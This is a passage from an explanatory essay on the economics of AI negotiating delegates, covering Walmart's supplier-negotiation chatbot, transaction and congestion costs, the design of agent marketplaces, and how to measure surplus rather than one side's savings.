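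Patience also mainly affected how the two sides split the surplus, and had less effect on efficiency, meaning how much surplus they created. Of the variation that the experiment's design could explain, patience accounted for 90% in the split but only 7% in efficiency. These percentages are less decisive than they sound, because the design explained just 15% of all the variation in the split and 7% of the variation in efficiency.

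### Evidence from supplier negotiations

Firms have used automated negotiators with suppliers for several years, and Walmart's is the best documented. About 20% of the company's more than 100,000 suppliers had signed standard terms, often without negotiation. According to Harvard Business Review's *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations*, hiring more buyers to negotiate with these small suppliers would have cost more than it gained. This is the same problem as in the table of second-hand goods, on a much larger scale.

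Walmart tried Pactum's negotiating chatbot on suppliers of things it uses rather than sells, such as shopping carts. Of about 100 suppliers invited, 89 took part, and the chatbot reached agreement with 64% of them, against a target of 20%, in 11 days on average. Savings averaged 1.5% of the spending negotiated, according to an article about the trial, and ProcureCon Supply Chain, a trade conference, repeats that figure. A Walmart vice president helped to write the article, so these figures aren't independent. The chatbot followed structured scripts, so it was less flexible than a language-model delegate, and people negotiated for the suppliers.

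Later figures are more favourable. PYMNTS's *Walmart Reportedly Finds 75% of Vendors Prefer Negotiating With Chatbot* traces an agreement rate of 68% and average savings of 3% to a press release from Pactum, which sells the software. Gizmodo reports that Darren Carithers, a Walmart executive, also gave the 68% figure. The claim that three in four suppliers preferred the chatbot comes from Walmart, and suppliers may hesitate to criticise a large customer's system.

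Other large firms have followed. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, by Revilla and Saenz, describes how Walmart lets AI settle terms, without human approval, for restocking some low-margin goods. The MIT Center for Transportation and Logistics reports that AI at Maersk, the shipping company, got better prices after more rounds with a supplier, but a person still approves the final agreement.

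None of these figures measures how much surplus the negotiations created. If Walmart saves 1.5% on a $100,000 contract, it gains $1,500, but the supplier may have lost the same amount. Both could gain if Walmart offered something in return that cost it little. In the pilot, it sometimes offered suppliers a chance to sell more in exchange for a discount, which could benefit a supplier with spare capacity.

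One side's gain can also be smaller than the other side's loss. Walmart's pilot extended its payment terms to an average of 35 days. Suppose a supplier that borrows at 12% a year has to wait 15 days longer for $100,000, which costs it about $493 in interest. If Walmart can borrow at 5%, keeping the money for those 15 days saves it about $205. Walmart would report a gain, but the two firms together would be about $288 worse off.

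A field experiment in China suggests that automation can also cost the buyer money. Cui, Zhang and Li had human and chatbot buyers ask for prices on 1688, Alibaba's wholesale platform. The platform connects 30 million business buyers and suppliers, according to Emory Business' *If we deploy automation without thinking strategically about intelligence*. Suppliers quoted higher prices to chatbots than to people. The gap narrowed when the chatbot signalled that it had a smart system for recommending suppliers, presumably because suppliers then expected it to compare quotes.

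### Costs that may rise

When sending an offer costs almost nothing, people send too many. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of job applications. AI makes it easy to write a tailored cover letter, so employers receive huge numbers of them and may find it harder to pick the right person. The same could happen to the car seller. Suppose 300 delegates ask about the car, and the seller spends a minute, worth $0.40, reading each message. The seller loses five hours, worth $120, while the buyers pay almost nothing to send the messages.

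A small charge per message would make buyers consider the burden their messages place on sellers. Cloudflare, which manages traffic for many websites, already lets site owners charge AI agents for visiting, and Shahidi and colleagues expect some social media sites to charge for posts. A marketplace could instead take a $1 deposit from each buyer and return it if the enquiry was serious, which would be easier on people with little money. The seller's delegate could also screen messages, but it might reject a good buyer who writes badly.

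Spending on better delegates can be wasteful in another way. Suppose a buyer and seller would each get $1,000 of surplus from a deal, and either could pay $100 for a better delegate that wins an extra $250 from a weaker one. If only the seller pays, the seller ends up with $1,150 and the buyer with $750. If both pay, their advantages cancel out and each ends up with $900. Neither wants to stop paying alone, because that would leave them with $750, so together they spend $200 on computing that creates no value for them. A better delegate isn't always wasteful, since it might also find ways to add value to the deal, such as including the winter tyres.

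Delegates could also bring back haggling where shops now post prices. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's example, the best bargaining rules beat a fixed price by only 1/64 of the range in which the limits might fall, or $62.50 for the car. At the earlier costs of $40 for people and $0.50 for delegates, haggling is worthwhile only if the range is wider than $2,560 for people or $32 for delegates. Delegates could therefore usefully haggle over a sofa with a range of $400, where the gain is $6.25, but not over a paperback.

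Those figures are for the best possible bargaining, in which both sides judge the odds correctly. A fixed price is much simpler because each person only has to decide whether to accept it.

### Designing markets for delegates

Good rules can reduce some of these costs. Coase pointed out that stock and commodity exchanges, which economists often treat as the nearest thing to perfect competition, regulate trading in great detail. They set the trading hours, the goods that can be traded, the terms of settlement and the way to resolve disputes. Coase argued that such rules, which economists often saw as attempts to limit competition, could also reduce transaction costs and so increase trade.

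Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, mostly researchers at Google DeepMind, ask in *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) what rules a market of AI agents would need. They call such a market a sandbox economy and classify it by whether someone designed it or it grew on its own, and by how easily its problems can spread to the rest of the economy. They expect that, without deliberate effort, a large agent economy will emerge by accident, with little to contain a crisis. A fully sealed market would be safe but useless, because people want their delegates to buy real things.

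One proposal is to give agents a separate currency and control its exchange for ordinary money. This might slow the spread of a crash, but it would do little for someone selling a car, because the seller wants dollars.

The currency makes more sense for sharing scarce things. Suppose two people's delegates want the same hotel room by the beach. One guest values it at 60 credits more than the next-best room, and the other at 20 credits more. The first guest's delegate could pay the other 40 credits to take the next-best room, and each guest would come out 20 credits ahead. The second delegate could then spend its credits on something its principal cares about more. But that delegate has a reason to exaggerate how much the beach room matters, so Myerson and Satterthwaite's problem can return.

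Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving every user the same number of credits and auctioning shared resources, an idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. The auction is meant to pass Dworkin's envy test, which requires that nobody prefer someone else's purchases and leftover credits to their own. Equal credits would stop rich users from simply outbidding poor ones, but Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that some delegates would still be better at bidding than others. People who don't use a delegate would also need some other way to take part.

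The paper also warns that delegates will engage in "high-frequency negotiation", bargaining ever faster and more often to get their users a better deal, much as trading firms compete over fractions of a second. A marketplace could reduce this race by collecting offers for an hour and then considering them together. The wait would hardly matter to the car seller, and a delegate that replied in one second would have no advantage over one that took ten minutes.

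### Telling efficiency from redistribution

The rate of agreement is a poor measure of how well a market works, or how well a single delegate performs. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), where language models run a simulated online business for a year, only 73 of 12,060 completed negotiations with honest suppliers ended without a deal. But no model bargained a supplier down to the supplier's cost, and the count excludes the 10.9% of negotiations that models abandoned.

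Savings are no better, because they cover only one side. A useful study would measure:

| What to measure | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Both sides' gains on the same deal | A buyer's saving that equals the seller's loss creates nothing |
| Deals that would not otherwise have happened | These can create surplus, like the sale of the bookcase |
| Time, computing and fees on both sides, including for failed talks | Small gains can disappear once everyone's costs are counted |
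| Delivery, quality and cancellations | A supplier may accept a lower price and then cut corners |
| Results for people without delegates | They may be paying for other people's gains |

Researchers can calculate the surplus exactly in a laboratory, where they can assign each person a limit. In a real market they have to estimate it, perhaps by asking both sides for their limits in confidence after the deal.

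Researchers also need to choose the right comparison. Suppose a study gives delegates to half of the people selling cars in a town. Those sellers get $200 more than before, and the other half get $200 less because buyers have gone elsewhere. Comparing the two groups shows a $400 advantage from having a delegate, even though sellers overall have gained nothing. To detect this, researchers could give delegates to everyone in some randomly chosen towns and to nobody in others, then compare the total surplus per person after costs. Similarly, Walmart could have its chatbot negotiate with a random half of its small suppliers in each line of business, leave the rest on standard terms, and track the suppliers' profits as well as its own savings. Suppliers also compete with one another, so a fuller test would vary which lines of business used the chatbot at all.
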